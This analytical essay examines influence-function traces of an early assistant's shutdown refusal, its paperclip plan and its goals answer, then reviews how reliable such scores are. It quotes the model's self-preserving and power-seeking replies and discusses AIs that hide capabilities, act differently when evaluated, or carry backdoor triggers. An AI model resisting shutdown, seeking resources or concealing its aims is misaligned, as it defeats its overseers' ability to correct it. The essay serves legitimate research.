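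The fifth text is a chatbot script that lists things a user might type and several possible replies to each. When asked whether it feels scared, the bot replies that it has no fear. It also denies feeling hate, anger or worry, and claims that bots never lie. A person is questioning a machine about its inner life, as the tester did, but the replies are nearly the opposite of the prototype's. The script could still make the refusal more likely by teaching the model how a machine talks about itself, in short first-person sentences that often begin "I do not".

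In the sixth text, a human narrator speaks with an alien mind that has entered the narrator's own. The aliens have interrogated three people and are deciding "whether to allow you to continue existing", and the narrator asks whether "you" means everyone on Earth and in orbit. The phrase "continue existing" dominated the smallest model's list, but this text also matches in subject. One can't tell from the text alone whether it made the list because of its wording or its subject.

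The seventh is a short comic story about a household AI called Joe, who won't unlock the front door because his owner, Sam, wants a takeaway. Sam had set Joe to make decisions that improve Sam's life, whether or not Sam agrees with them, and Joe has taken this literally. He has frozen Sam's cards, applied for a job in Sam's name and ended Sam's relationship by text message. He has also told Sam's manager that Sam's grandmother has died, after estimating a 0.4 per cent chance that the manager will check.

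Joe is the only machine in the ten that deceives anyone, but he is open with Sam about what he has done and hides none of his aims from him. He also politely refuses Sam in words that echo HAL's most famous line, though nobody is threatening to switch him off.

The eighth text is hard to connect with the refusal at all. A man named Gus pays for a truck with a $40,000 document that turns out to be worthless, a bankruptcy court has the truck towed away, and the dealer files an insurance claim for theft. Gus does break bad news over the phone, but people do that in many other texts.

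The ninth text comes from a forum where people talk to someone playing a mechanical visitor from space. They ask who built it and whether it has feelings like a human. One participant, who also seems to be playing a machine, offers a copy of its memory and personality. It says this is voluntary and that it would like a copy back for safekeeping, if that isn't contrary to "my continued function".

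The tenth text argues that the law can't compel people to donate bone marrow, even when a child will die without it, and that the same principle protects a woman who decides to end a pregnancy. It then continues into an appeal for a prisoner's release. It doesn't mention machines, and the person who refuses isn't the one who would die. The tester had asked for the prototype's consent, and the text shares with the prototype's answer the idea of withholding consent.

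### How much of the list is science fiction

| Rank | Text | Kind | Machine character | Closest link to the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HAL's countdown | Science fiction | Yes | A machine that enjoys its work and regrets a parting |
| 2 | Man in the desert | Joke, told as a story | No | Facing death |
| 3 | Geometric shapes | Fictional dialogue | No | Talk of existing |
| 4 | Blog on jihadism | Non-fiction | No | The word "continuation" |
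| 5 | Chatbot script | Script | Yes | A machine answering questions about its feelings |
| 6 | Aliens judging humanity | Science fiction | No | "Continue existing", in the same sense |
| 7 | Household AI | Science fiction | Yes | A machine politely refusing a human |
| 8 | Truck dealer | Account of an insurance claim | No | None evident |
| 9 | Machine visitor | Forum role-play | Yes | Voluntary choice and continued function |
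| 10 | Bodily donation | Legal and moral argument | No | Withholding consent |

Grosse and colleagues describe the largest model's influential texts as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a human or a living thing, often with some desire for self-preservation. The ten texts they print only partly fit this description. Three are stories or role-play with an AI character (HAL, Joe and the machine visitor), and the total rises to five if the aliens and the geometric shapes count as science fiction. A character's own life is plainly at stake only in the desert joke and the alien judgement, and the characters in danger are human. None of the ten texts has a machine that objects to being shut down.

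The summary may rest on a longer list, since Grosse and colleagues read the top 50 or 100 texts for some other queries. In the appendix, they more carefully write only that several top texts connect to survival instincts and interactions with AI systems. Anthropic similarly mentions themes like survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs in its public summary, which seems a fair description of about half the list. Another reader might sort one or two texts differently, but most of them would count as science fiction about lifelike machines only under a very loose definition.

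None of the top ten texts is about AI risk. The closest is the story of Joe, whose trouble comes from a badly chosen objective, a standard worry among safety researchers, though it is unclear whether the writer took the idea from them. The corpus probably did contain writing about AI risk, because such articles ranked among the top results when Grosse and colleagues traced two other answers, one about making paperclips and one about the assistant's goals. Some may rank just below the top ten for the refusal. Still, this evidence suggests that the prototype's way of refusing owes more to dialogue and storytelling than to essays on machine goals.

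### A text from a different search

The paper's opening figure shows another text for the largest model, in which the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue. Body wants to sleep, Bowels won't allow it, and Depression asks whether they could all just stop breathing. The writer reports always making it through. Grosse and colleagues call this the third sequence and group it with the HAL and desert texts under a common theme, a desire to keep living or operating when faced with an ending.

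The label on the illness text, however, shows that it came from a separate search, in which a program first picked the 10,000 texts that shared the most words with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The influence calculation then ranked only those. Grosse and colleagues warn that this step biases the results because it excludes texts that resemble the answer in meaning but not in vocabulary. In the unfiltered search, the third-ranked text is the one about geometric shapes, which doesn't fit the survival theme. The illness text is still some evidence for the theme, because the calculation ranked a text about suffering and endurance highly among 10,000 candidates chosen for their wording. But it doesn't show that survival stories dominated the unfiltered list.

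Even the unfiltered list probably leaves out some texts. Grosse and colleagues normally exclude texts whose influence falls on very few tokens, and this rule may well remove texts that share only a short phrase with the answer. If so, the lists look more thematic than the raw ranking would. For one arithmetic query, they skipped five of the smallest model's top texts, which just repeated tokens such as "add".

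For seven other queries, the paper includes contractors' descriptions of the top six texts at several model sizes and marks the rejected texts. It doesn't do this for the shutdown query, so readers can't see how many texts the rule removed from that query's list.

### Copying and abstraction

The trace counts most strongly against the idea that the model copied its refusal from a training text. Grosse and colleagues found no text with sentences nearly identical to the refusal, even though the search that filtered by shared words should have been good at finding one. To check that the method can detect copying, they also tested six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, and for each one the most influential texts contained the passage itself. They concede that a model might still memorise texts in subtler ways.

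For the refusal and many other queries, the texts traced for the larger models had some resemblance in meaning to the query, rather than just matching its words. In one query, a user who claims to need false information asks for the name of Canada's prime minister, and the assistant names Justin Bieber and says he made Nickelback the official government band. The top 50 texts for the smallest model all contain words from the exchange, such as "Nickelback", while those for the largest include political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, the smallest model's texts include one about a lawsuit over the clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's include a trigonometry lesson and a worked calculation about friends.

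The growth is smaller for simple facts. Even for the smallest model, the most influential text for the query about measuring inflation states the answer. This makes sense, since a model doesn't need much abstraction to learn a phrase that many documents contain. But nobody had written down the prototype's refusal, so a model could only put it together from texts about other things.

Word matches persist in the largest model too. One query is about whether the assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness modules should trade favours, and the contractors found a passage on emissions trading among the six most influential texts. The blog on jihadism fits the same pattern. Abstraction of this kind seems to add to word matching without fully replacing it.

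### The refusal in Korean and Turkish

Translation helps separate the influence of meaning from that of spelling, because a Korean sentence shares almost no tokens with an English one. Grosse and colleagues translated the tester's question and the refusal into Korean and Turkish. For each of the four model sizes, they took the ten English texts that most influenced the English refusal and measured their influence on the two translations. At 810 million parameters, the texts had almost no influence on the translated answers. Their influence rose with each step in size, and Grosse said in his talk that at 52 billion it was as strong as on the English original. The paper shows these results as shades of colour, so the comparison is approximate. The Turkish answer also nearly repeats its sentence about enjoying life and learning, though this probably matters little.

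The translations show that the link between the training texts and the refusal doesn't depend on matching English words. But the experiment doesn't establish whether the larger model had formed an idea of wanting to survive that it could express in any language. The model may only represent simpler ideas, such as "continuation" or "consent", in much the same way in all three languages, and then even the blog on jihadism could influence a Korean refusal.

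Grosse and colleagues ran the same test on the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", which expresses no wish, and the influence of English texts on its translations also grew with model size. The result is therefore good evidence that larger models share knowledge across languages, but much weaker evidence about what they shared in the case of the refusal.

### Testing which part of a text matters

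Editing the texts would be the quickest way to find out which parts of them influenced the refusal. Scoring an invented training text takes little compute. Grosse and colleagues scored sentences stating made-up facts, such as the first president of an imaginary republic, and changed one part at a time to see which parts affected the score. They report no such edits for the refusal.

One could test whether the theme of survival affects the influence scores by editing it out of the texts, for example by giving the man in the desert a full bottle of water while keeping the snake, or by letting HAL count down without regret. If the scores hardly changed, the theme would have little to do with them. One could also cut the sentence about the experiment from the prototype's answer, which would probably lower the score of the blog on jihadism sharply.

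Grosse and colleagues used Anthropic's own models and pretraining data, so outsiders can't simply rerun their search. To repeat it, they would need a model whose training data is public, like those behind the phrase-matching tool that Liu and colleagues built. The list would be different because the corpus and model would differ, but readers could look at every text in the ranking, including any that a filter removed. The repeat would be most informative if stories about machines again ranked above essays about them, since ten texts from one corpus are too few to establish a general pattern.

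## Answers traced to writing about AI risk, and the step from there to deception

Influence functions traced the refusal to passages about HAL and a man in a desert. Early versions of the assistant also gave answers that sounded like a more dangerous AI. One user asked for a good plan to make a large number of paperclips and added, "Let's think like a superintelligent goal-directed agent." The assistant proposed a massive automated factory, which it would defend against any attempt to shut down production and run until resources were exhausted. When asked only "What are your goals?", the assistant replied that it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible "in order to survive and thrive", and defend itself against threats from humans.

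Grosse and colleagues traced both answers in the same way as the refusal. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they report that the top texts were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AIs. No AI-risk writing appeared in the top ten for the refusal.

### The paperclip plan

The question about paperclips clearly alludes to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and that therefore turns everything it can reach into them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and people who write about AI safety have used it for years.

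Grosse and colleagues print the five most influential texts for the largest model. Three of them concern machines whose aims could clash with ours. The top one is about a video game in which the player is the paperclip AI and ends by using up the last gram of matter in the universe. The fourth speculates about machines becoming self-aware, then switches abruptly to the abstract of an article on climate communication. The fifth is an essay on why an AI with almost any goal would want to gain power. Its writer argues that even an AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips might keep building machinery to check its count.

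The other two don't. One is a passage on probability from Bostrom's paper arguing that we may be living in a computer simulation. The other is an interview with Bostrom and David Pearce, another philosopher, about abolishing suffering. The obvious link to the query is Bostrom. Perhaps the model has learned to associate prompts about superintelligent agents with a certain circle of writers, so almost anything from that circle makes the answer slightly more likely.

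"Almost entirely" is therefore somewhat too strong for the five printed texts, but it probably fits the longer list better. In his talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said that the top 20 were all similar to posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and that many of them mentioned the paperclip maximizer.

The paper gives only one score for the largest model, 0.075 for the fourth text. One more copy of that text would make the whole plan about 8 per cent more likely. The top text for the smallest model scored 0.910 but is little more than the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, so a high score doesn't guarantee a meaningful link.

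Grosse also said in the talk that the same question about staplers doesn't produce this sort of response, and he called the word "paper clips" tainted. If the model were really planning, the product shouldn't matter, since people can switch off a stapler factory as easily as a paperclip factory. The difference suggests that the model recognised a famous example and continued it. Grosse gave no transcripts or counts, though, so we don't know what the stapler answers looked like or how often anyone tried.

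A second paperclip query supports the same conclusion. The user tells the assistant that it now has ten times as many parameters and asks for a plan for producing paperclips. The prompt doesn't mention superintelligence or goal-directed agents, yet the assistant suggests turning all available matter on earth into paperclips and then looking to space.

### The assistant that wanted to survive

"What are your goals?" has no such trigger, which makes the answer more worrying. Nobody asked the assistant to think like anything.

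For the smallest model, the top text is a jumble of advice about hacking Minecraft servers, with a line about gathering resources, surviving and defending yourself against hostile players that is close to the assistant's own wording. For the largest model, Grosse and colleagues show a passage from an essay on AI risk, with a score of 0.088. The writer argues that a machine with a specific purpose will wish to preserve its own existence, a trait we usually associate with living things. Nobody has to build this wish in, because a machine can't achieve its purpose if it is dead. In the writer's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a strong desire to disable its own off switch, or even to kill people who might interfere. The writer also argues that we can't rely on switching such machines off, and that the safety problem looks solvable but not easy.

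### A good answer with similar sources

Influence functions also linked AI-risk writing to an answer that most people would approve of. A user told the assistant that it had separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and suggested that the modules take turns, giving a slightly harmful reply now in exchange for a slightly unhelpful one later. The assistant called this a terrible idea that would encourage "a race to the bottom", and said that no AI system should make such a deal.

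The smallest model's example for this query is a complaint about online parody that happens to contain the phrase "race to the bottom". The largest model's top text, with a score of 0.126, is about designing an AI's objectives. Its writer imagines a cleaning robot that damages the floor by experimenting with a wire brush, or throws out a new office plant because it has never seen one. The writer advises designers to plan for the worst case and not assume ideal conditions.

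According to the contractors who summarised the top six texts, two others were about AI. One covered misconceptions about the movement for beneficial AI, and the other was an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The remaining three were the passage on emissions trading, a story about a slug that believes it is a snail without a shell, and a paid internet troll's recollections.

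Writing about AI risk is varied. The cleaning robot is clumsy and has no self-interest, and the advice about it seems to have made the model more likely to turn down a harmful bargain.

### Imitation and planning

Grosse and colleagues think these answers came from imitation, which they place somewhere between stitching phrases together and planning on the character's behalf. A model that imitates has learned how certain kinds of agent tend to behave, perhaps without understanding why.

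They found influential texts describing AIs that behave like this. As with the refusal, they found no near-identical sentences in the training texts and no influential texts about complex plans. Imitation is the simpler hypothesis and explains the results, so they argue by Occam's razor that there is no need to assume planning.

The paper's summary of findings says the results suggest "imitation rather than sophisticated planning". The detailed discussion is more cautious and calls the evidence against planning weak, since the ability to plan could be spread over many texts.

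The cautious version seems right, partly because of how influence is distributed. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. In a search of ten million texts, 1 per cent is 100,000 texts. Nobody reads more than a tiny part of that. Business plans, chess commentaries and project manuals could together contribute more to the paperclip answer than every LessWrong post in the top 20, without a single one appearing there. (This measure ignores negative influence, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that it understates how concentrated the influence is.)

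The argument also depends on too sharp a contrast between imitation and planning. To continue a story about a schemer well, a model has to work out what the schemer would do next, which takes something like planning on the schemer's behalf. A model could learn from risk articles what a superintelligent AI is supposed to want, and use an ability learned elsewhere to work out the steps. The risk articles would probably still have the highest influence scores. I don't think the paperclip answer shows whether the model planned, since its seven steps are vague enough to produce without planning.

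### A character or a reason

A model could learn two things from the coffee passage. One is the character of a machine that wants to stay alive and will fight to do so. The other is the reasoning that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off.

The difference matters for safety because developers can hope to train a character away by teaching the model to play a different one, but the reason for avoiding shutdown applies to any system with a goal. Even a kind assistant that only wants to help can't help anyone while it is off. The whole passage gets a single score, so the trace can't show whether the model picked up the character or the reason.

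The answer hints that the model learned the character of an AI that wants to survive, but not most of the argument for why it would. In the essay, survival is a means to an end such as fetching coffee. The assistant mostly reverses this, since it wants resources in order to survive and never names a task that a shutdown would prevent. The paperclip plan does keep the argument's structure, because defending the factory serves the making of paperclips, but a model that had learned the general reason should have applied it to staplers too. This is only a hint, because a model could know the argument and leave it out of a short reply.

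An experiment on word order also suggests that this kind of learning can be shallow. Grosse and colleagues measured the influence of invented sentences about Zorald Pfaff, first president of the imaginary Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped to that of the name alone. The influence scores therefore reflect learning to predict what usually follows a cue. An essay might teach a model to follow talk of an AI's goals with talk of survival and power, without teaching it how the two are connected. Full training might still generalise in ways the scores miss.

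One could test the coffee passage directly by scoring it once without the explanation, and once with the explanation but with a human messenger in place of the robot. The paper reports no such test.

### From an open statement to a deception

In one sentence of the fourth paperclip text, the one about self-aware machines, the writer suggests that an AI with a motive for self-preservation might hide its true capabilities until it was well protected against human intervention. This is close to what safety researchers mean by scheming, and the text made the paperclip answer more likely.

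But the assistant doesn't conceal its intentions in this answer. It tells the user that it would defend the factory against attempts to shut it down. The passage probably got its score because it discusses superintelligence and self-preservation, or just because of its general style, although we can't confirm this from the score. The assistant is equally open in its answer about goals. Grosse and colleagues add that this version of the assistant role-played a misaligned AI in many situations, and often added a disclaimer that the role-play was unrealistic or unethical.

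None of the answers in the study is clearly deceptive, though three come close in different ways. The assistant that named Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister gave false information because the user asked for it. In another exchange, the user asked for a coded message that would look like gibberish to a human but mean "Produce as many paperclips as possible". The assistant wrote one and explained that it had used a simple letter-substitution cipher, so it misled nobody.

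The third case is harder to judge. When asked for its objective function, the assistant replied that it wanted to help people and had no ulterior motives, which is what both an honest assistant and a deceptive one would say. Grosse and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model does not share human values but gives the answers users would associate with an unthreatening AI. They thought this very unlikely in the models of the time. They list the query among their role-play examples but leave it out of their discussion of role-play.

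The query's top texts might not have helped much anyway. Articles on AI safety discuss both honest assistants and assistants that only pretend to be honest, so finding these articles at the top of the list would be consistent with either. A more useful query would include written reasoning in which the model decides to hide something, followed by the misleading answer.

### What fine-tuning would do to these personas

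The traces cover only what pretraining made possible. The persona account of Marks and colleagues may help explain what fine-tuning adds. In the more exact version of that account, each fine-tuning example raises the weight of the personas that predicted the desired reply and lowers the weight of the others.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for deception. Suppose pretraining leaves three possible personas: a helpful one with a weight of 90 per cent, an open power-seeker with 9 per cent, and a concealed power-seeker with 1 per cent. The helpful persona gives the desired reply to a typical question with probability 0.9, and the open power-seeker with probability 0.3. The concealed power-seeker wants to look helpful, so its probability is also 0.9.

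| Persona | Before fine-tuning | After ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 98.9% |
| Open power-seeker | 9% | about 1 in 600,000 |
| Concealed power-seeker | 1% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminates the persona that openly seeks power, but it can't separate the helpful persona from the one that conceals its plans, because both give the same replies. Grosse and colleagues traced answers from the open power-seeker, which ordinary fine-tuning should remove fairly easily. They traced none from the concealed one, which is more dangerous. Real fine-tuning is messier than this, and developers can look for situations in which the helpful and concealed personas would behave differently. But the example shows why we learn little about which texts would make a finished assistant deceptive by tracing an alarming answer from an early one.

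Grosse suggested at the end of his talk that if models started scheming against us, the cause would probably be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. If he is right, AI-risk writing matters less than critics fear. It could still matter a little, because a model that fine-tuning pushes towards dishonesty may draw on whatever it has read about dishonest AIs. Grosse and colleagues similarly explain that fine-tuning is hard to analyse with influence functions because what a model learns from it depends on a complex body of information absorbed in pretraining.

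### Whether the traces implicate AI-risk writing

People who blame AI-risk writing can point out that it must be a tiny part of any web corpus, yet it made up most of the training documents ranked most influential for two answers in the voice of a power-seeking AI. One of those answers was a reply to a neutral question.

They can also argue that describing a behaviour is enough to teach it. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added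 them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This is close to the worry about deception, because an AI that secretly sought power would also act differently when observed. Risk essays contain many descriptions of AIs that do this.

But the documents in those experiments were about a particular named assistant, while most risk essays are about hypothetical future machines. A model would have to apply the essays' descriptions to itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this more directly by changing how much writing about AI the training data contains.

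The traces may, however, show little more than a shared topic. When Grosse and colleagues had the largest model complete a sentence about who brought the Ring to Mount Doom, all six of the top texts that contractors described were about *The Lord of the Rings*. A model's plan to make paperclips as a superintelligent agent will naturally be traced to writing about superintelligent agents and paperclips. The high ranks show where the model's material came from, but not that the model would have been harmless without it. Many films and novels feature machines that want power, and a model trained only on those might have answered the question about goals just as badly, though in a more theatrical style.

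The style of the answers could also explain why their sources differ so much. The answer about goals uses words common in essays, such as "resources", "capabilities" and "threats", and its top texts were essays. The top texts for the chattier refusal were largely stories and dialogue. If the assistant had expressed the same ambitions in the style of a film villain, the top texts might have been film scripts.

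There seems to be good evidence that AI-risk writing supplied much of the content of these two answers. There is much weaker evidence that it made the model more inclined to seek power when nobody had raised the subject, since the only support is one reply to one question about goals. On deception, the traces contain only one sentence about concealment, in a text that raised the likelihood of an answer that concealed nothing.

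## Whether influence scores predict what retraining would do

An influence score predicts the result of a training run that nobody has carried out. If a story made the refusal more likely, a model trained without that story should be a little less likely to refuse. Researchers have tested such predictions by retraining, mostly on small networks, and the results depend heavily on model size and on what they count as retraining.

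### Ways to check a score

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining. Researchers delete one text, train again, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. Starting the new run from random parameters (a cold start) shows what the model would be like if it had never seen the text. Continuing from the finished model (a warm start) takes much less compute, but it only shows how the finished model changes when training continues without the text.

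Noise makes this test hard to use. Two training runs on identical data usually produce slightly different models, because they start from different random parameters and process the texts in a different order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-probability of the refusal varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that deleting a certain story would lower it by 0.1. Researchers would need about 200 runs with the story and 200 without it to get the standard error of the difference to half the size of the effect.

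Deleting many texts at once has a bigger effect than deleting one. The linear datamodeling score, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) credits to Park and colleagues, tests whether the summed influence scores of a group of texts predict the effect of training on that group. Researchers train a separate model on each of many subsets of the data and record the log-probability that each model gives to the answer. They then add up the influence scores of the texts in each subset. The score is the correlation between these sums and the log-probabilities.

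For example, researchers could train a model on each pair of four texts with influence scores of 0.4 (A), 0.3 (B), 0.1 (C) and −0.2 (D).

| Texts in the subset | Sum of influence scores | Log-probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | −80 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −83 |
| B and C | 0.4 | −81 |
| A and D | 0.2 | −84 |
| B and D | 0.1 | −86 |
| C and D | −0.1 | −85 |

The two columns put the subsets in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the real differences are more than seven times as large as the predicted ones. A high linear datamodeling score therefore means the predicted ranking is accurate, but the predicted sizes may still be far off.

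Retraining on random subsets comes closer than leave-one-out retraining to the question about AI-risk writing, which concerns thousands of texts. But random subsets all contain roughly the same mix of genres, so scores that predict these results well could still be wrong about the effect of removing a whole genre. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, that the test takes hundreds of training runs, which makes it impractical for all but fairly small models.

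An option that takes less compute is to fine-tune a model on the top-ranked texts, or on data with those texts removed, and compare it with a model fine-tuned with the same number of random texts added or removed. This tests whether the ranking is useful for changing the model, but not whether any individual score is right. Researchers can also skip the retraining, plant texts of a known kind in the data, and check whether the ranking finds them. The weakness is that this assumes the planted texts caused the behaviour.

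### Leave-one-out tests on deep networks

Koh and Liang had some success using influence scores to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining, but on an image classifier with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and were pessimistic about how well the scores work there.

One test used a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, for which the curvature matrix could be calculated exactly. With weight decay, which penalises large parameters, the rank correlation between the influence scores and the results of warm-start retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.51. Widening the layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The formula itself can therefore produce poor scores, even when the calculation takes no shortcuts.

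On images of handwritten digits, the 2,600-parameter network reached 0.87 for the test image it found hardest, while ResNet-50, a much deeper network, reached 0.22. Results for the small network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Basu and colleagues also found that the scores were much better for the most influential training images than for those ranked lower, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who reads only the top-ranked results.

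Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and a network with 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, the correlation between influence scores and retraining results over the 50 most influential photographs was below 0.15. But the retraining results were very noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, which could easily exceed the effect of removing one photograph. They suggest deleting groups of images instead. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. According to Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, they attributed part of the poor match to the design of the evaluation.

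### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues measured the sources of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. They started with cold-start retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate, recording how far the network's outputs moved at each step. The first three steps give the warm-start gap (from starting at the trained weights), the proximity gap (from the distance penalty) and the non-convergence gap (from unfinished training). The last two give the linearisation error (from the straight-line approximation) and the solver error (from solving the equations only roughly).

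For logistic regression, a simple model with a single best setting, all five were small. For neural networks, the gaps dominated, so the scores matched the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the substitute for retraining that Bae and colleagues proposed, far better than they matched retraining. These are the correlations for networks trained on the handwritten digits:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
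|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples for each network, so the first two columns are probably quite noisy. They also picked the examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues tested the most influential ones, which may be why LeNet did so much better in the earlier study (0.83 for its hardest image). Still, nothing in the first two columns looks like a dependable prediction of retraining.

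The study's only language model was a two-layer transformer. The largest source of mismatch between its influence scores and retraining was the non-convergence gap, which Bae and colleagues consider a minor problem. As they removed more examples from an image classifier's training data, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. Adding up thousands of scores to predict the effect of removing all AI-risk writing would run into both problems.

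### How the 2023 traces were validated

Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the PBRF, first on small networks and then on their 810-million-parameter language model. They didn't compare them with retraining, which they thought would take far too much computation and was a poor match for what influence functions estimate. For the language model, they used 500 random training texts and five queries, including the shutdown refusal. They approximated the PBRF by running many optimisation steps, since they couldn't be sure of solving for it accurately at that size.

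EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the slower method, LiSSA, and both matched it better than the plain product of gradients did. This supports the shortcuts in EK-FAC. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of the influence of groups of texts, still uses the PBRF, not retraining, as its reference.

The check has little bearing on the HAL scene, though. It included only the smallest language model, whose top texts for the refusal were mostly matches on phrases like "continue existing". The stories and dialogues came from the model with 52 billion parameters, which Grosse and colleagues didn't check against the PBRF. The result is also an average over five queries, so the scores for the refusal could have matched the PBRF better or worse than the rest. A good correlation over 500 random texts doesn't guarantee the right order among the top ten of ten million, where the scores are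 extreme. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave aside how well the PBRF itself captures what happens in training.

### Poor results on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, planted texts of known kinds and checked whether influence methods could find them. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which uses less compute because it freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. They tested LiSSA, a faster method called DataInf, and the plain product of gradients, but not EK-FAC. They compared these with a simple search for training texts with similar internal representations.

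In the first test, the fine-tuning data mixed harmful instructions and replies with ordinary ones, and the model began to comply with harmful requests. In the second, the method had to find training texts in the same category as the query, such as sentences expressing the same emotion or arithmetic problems of the same kind. In the third, trigger phrases made the model misbehave, and the method had to find training examples with the same trigger as the query. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for Llama 2.

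| Test | Three influence methods | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts, half of the data | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful texts, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion (five categories) | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same sentence transformation (ten categories) | 14.0–39.0 | 100 |
| Same arithmetic problem type (ten categories) | 98.0–99.0 | 100 |
| Same trigger, one trigger in use | 72.0–73.0 | 100 |
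| Same trigger, five triggers in use | 26.0–42.6 | 100 |

Some of these figures are hardly better than guessing. In one example, the model gave instructions for insider trading, and DataInf traced them to a text about recycling paper, while the similarity search found instructions for identity theft.

These tests favour similarity search because they define the right answer as a text of the same kind, whereas a harmful example the model had already learned perfectly should get a low influence score. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the texts each method ranked highest, and the models trained on the similarity search's choices did better on the emotion and sentence tasks. That result is harder to attribute to how the tests define the right answer.

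They offer three explanations. The first is that with LoRA, the curvature matrix is nearly zero in most directions, so after damping its inverse is close to a constant, and the scores reduce to plain products of gradients. (The same thing happens in the two-parameter example when λ is very large.) Their curvature-based methods did perform much like the plain product. But the argument is incomplete, because the training texts' gradients lie mainly in the few directions where the curvature isn't zero. The second is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients keep shifting until it does.

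Li and colleagues regard the third explanation as the most basic. Influence functions rely on changes in the parameters, which may not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless texts and fine-tuning on harmful ones moved the parameters equally far, by 0.13, but only the harmful texts made the model comply with harmful requests, in 91 per cent of cases. This argument seems less convincing, because an influence score depends on the direction of the change as well as its length, and two changes of equal length can easily have opposite effects on an answer.

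### A prediction that fine-tuning confirmed

Influence functions have also correctly predicted at least one surprising result. In the word-order experiment by Grosse and colleagues, the description of the imaginary president Zorald Pfaff lost its influence when the name came first. This suggested that a model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A".

A few weeks later, Lukas Berglund and colleagues published fine-tuning experiments on what they called the reversal curse. They trained models on invented facts, for example that a made-up person had composed a made-up piece of music. When they asked who had composed the piece, the right name was no more likely than a random one. They actually trained models on new sentences, so the confirmation didn't depend on the approximations in EK-FAC.

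However, this was a favourable test. Fine-tuning a finished model on a few new sentences is very close to the small change that an influence score describes, and the prediction was that a text would have no effect. Correctly predicting which of ten million texts has the most effect is harder, and harder still when the model's answer expresses a character's wishes rather than a fact.

### Newer estimators

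One line of research tries to improve the curvature matrix. Hong and colleagues compared the approximations one at a time and found that a more accurate matrix consistently gave better scores. Most of the error came from the eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. They also report that their method ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and refines it step by step, is more accurate than EK-FAC alone across several kinds of network. Their own experiments used small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images, so it isn't clear that the finding carries over to language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried the eigenvalue correction on models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and saw no clear improvement.

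Other methods, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, trace how a small change in a text's weight carries through later training updates to the finished model. In principle, this could catch texts that mattered mainly early in training, which ordinary influence scores may miss. Sindlinger and colleagues say these methods may match leave-one-out retraining more closely, but left them out of their comparison because the methods don't scale well to many queries.

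A third approach is to account for random variation between training runs. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by Mlodozeniec and colleagues that much of the apparent error in leave-one-out tests comes from this randomness. It would then make more sense to predict how a text changes the typical outcome over many runs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes a similar method that replaces the single finished model with an average over many parameter settings that fit the data, without inverting a curvature matrix.

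Benchmarks give a rough idea of how accurate the practical methods are on language models. Jiao and colleagues tested methods on three tasks, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but they couldn't run EK-FAC on the larger models. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored how well each method ranked them, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets less than 0.01. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, EK-FAC scored 0.61, and WildGuard, a classifier built to spot unsafe text, scored 0.83.

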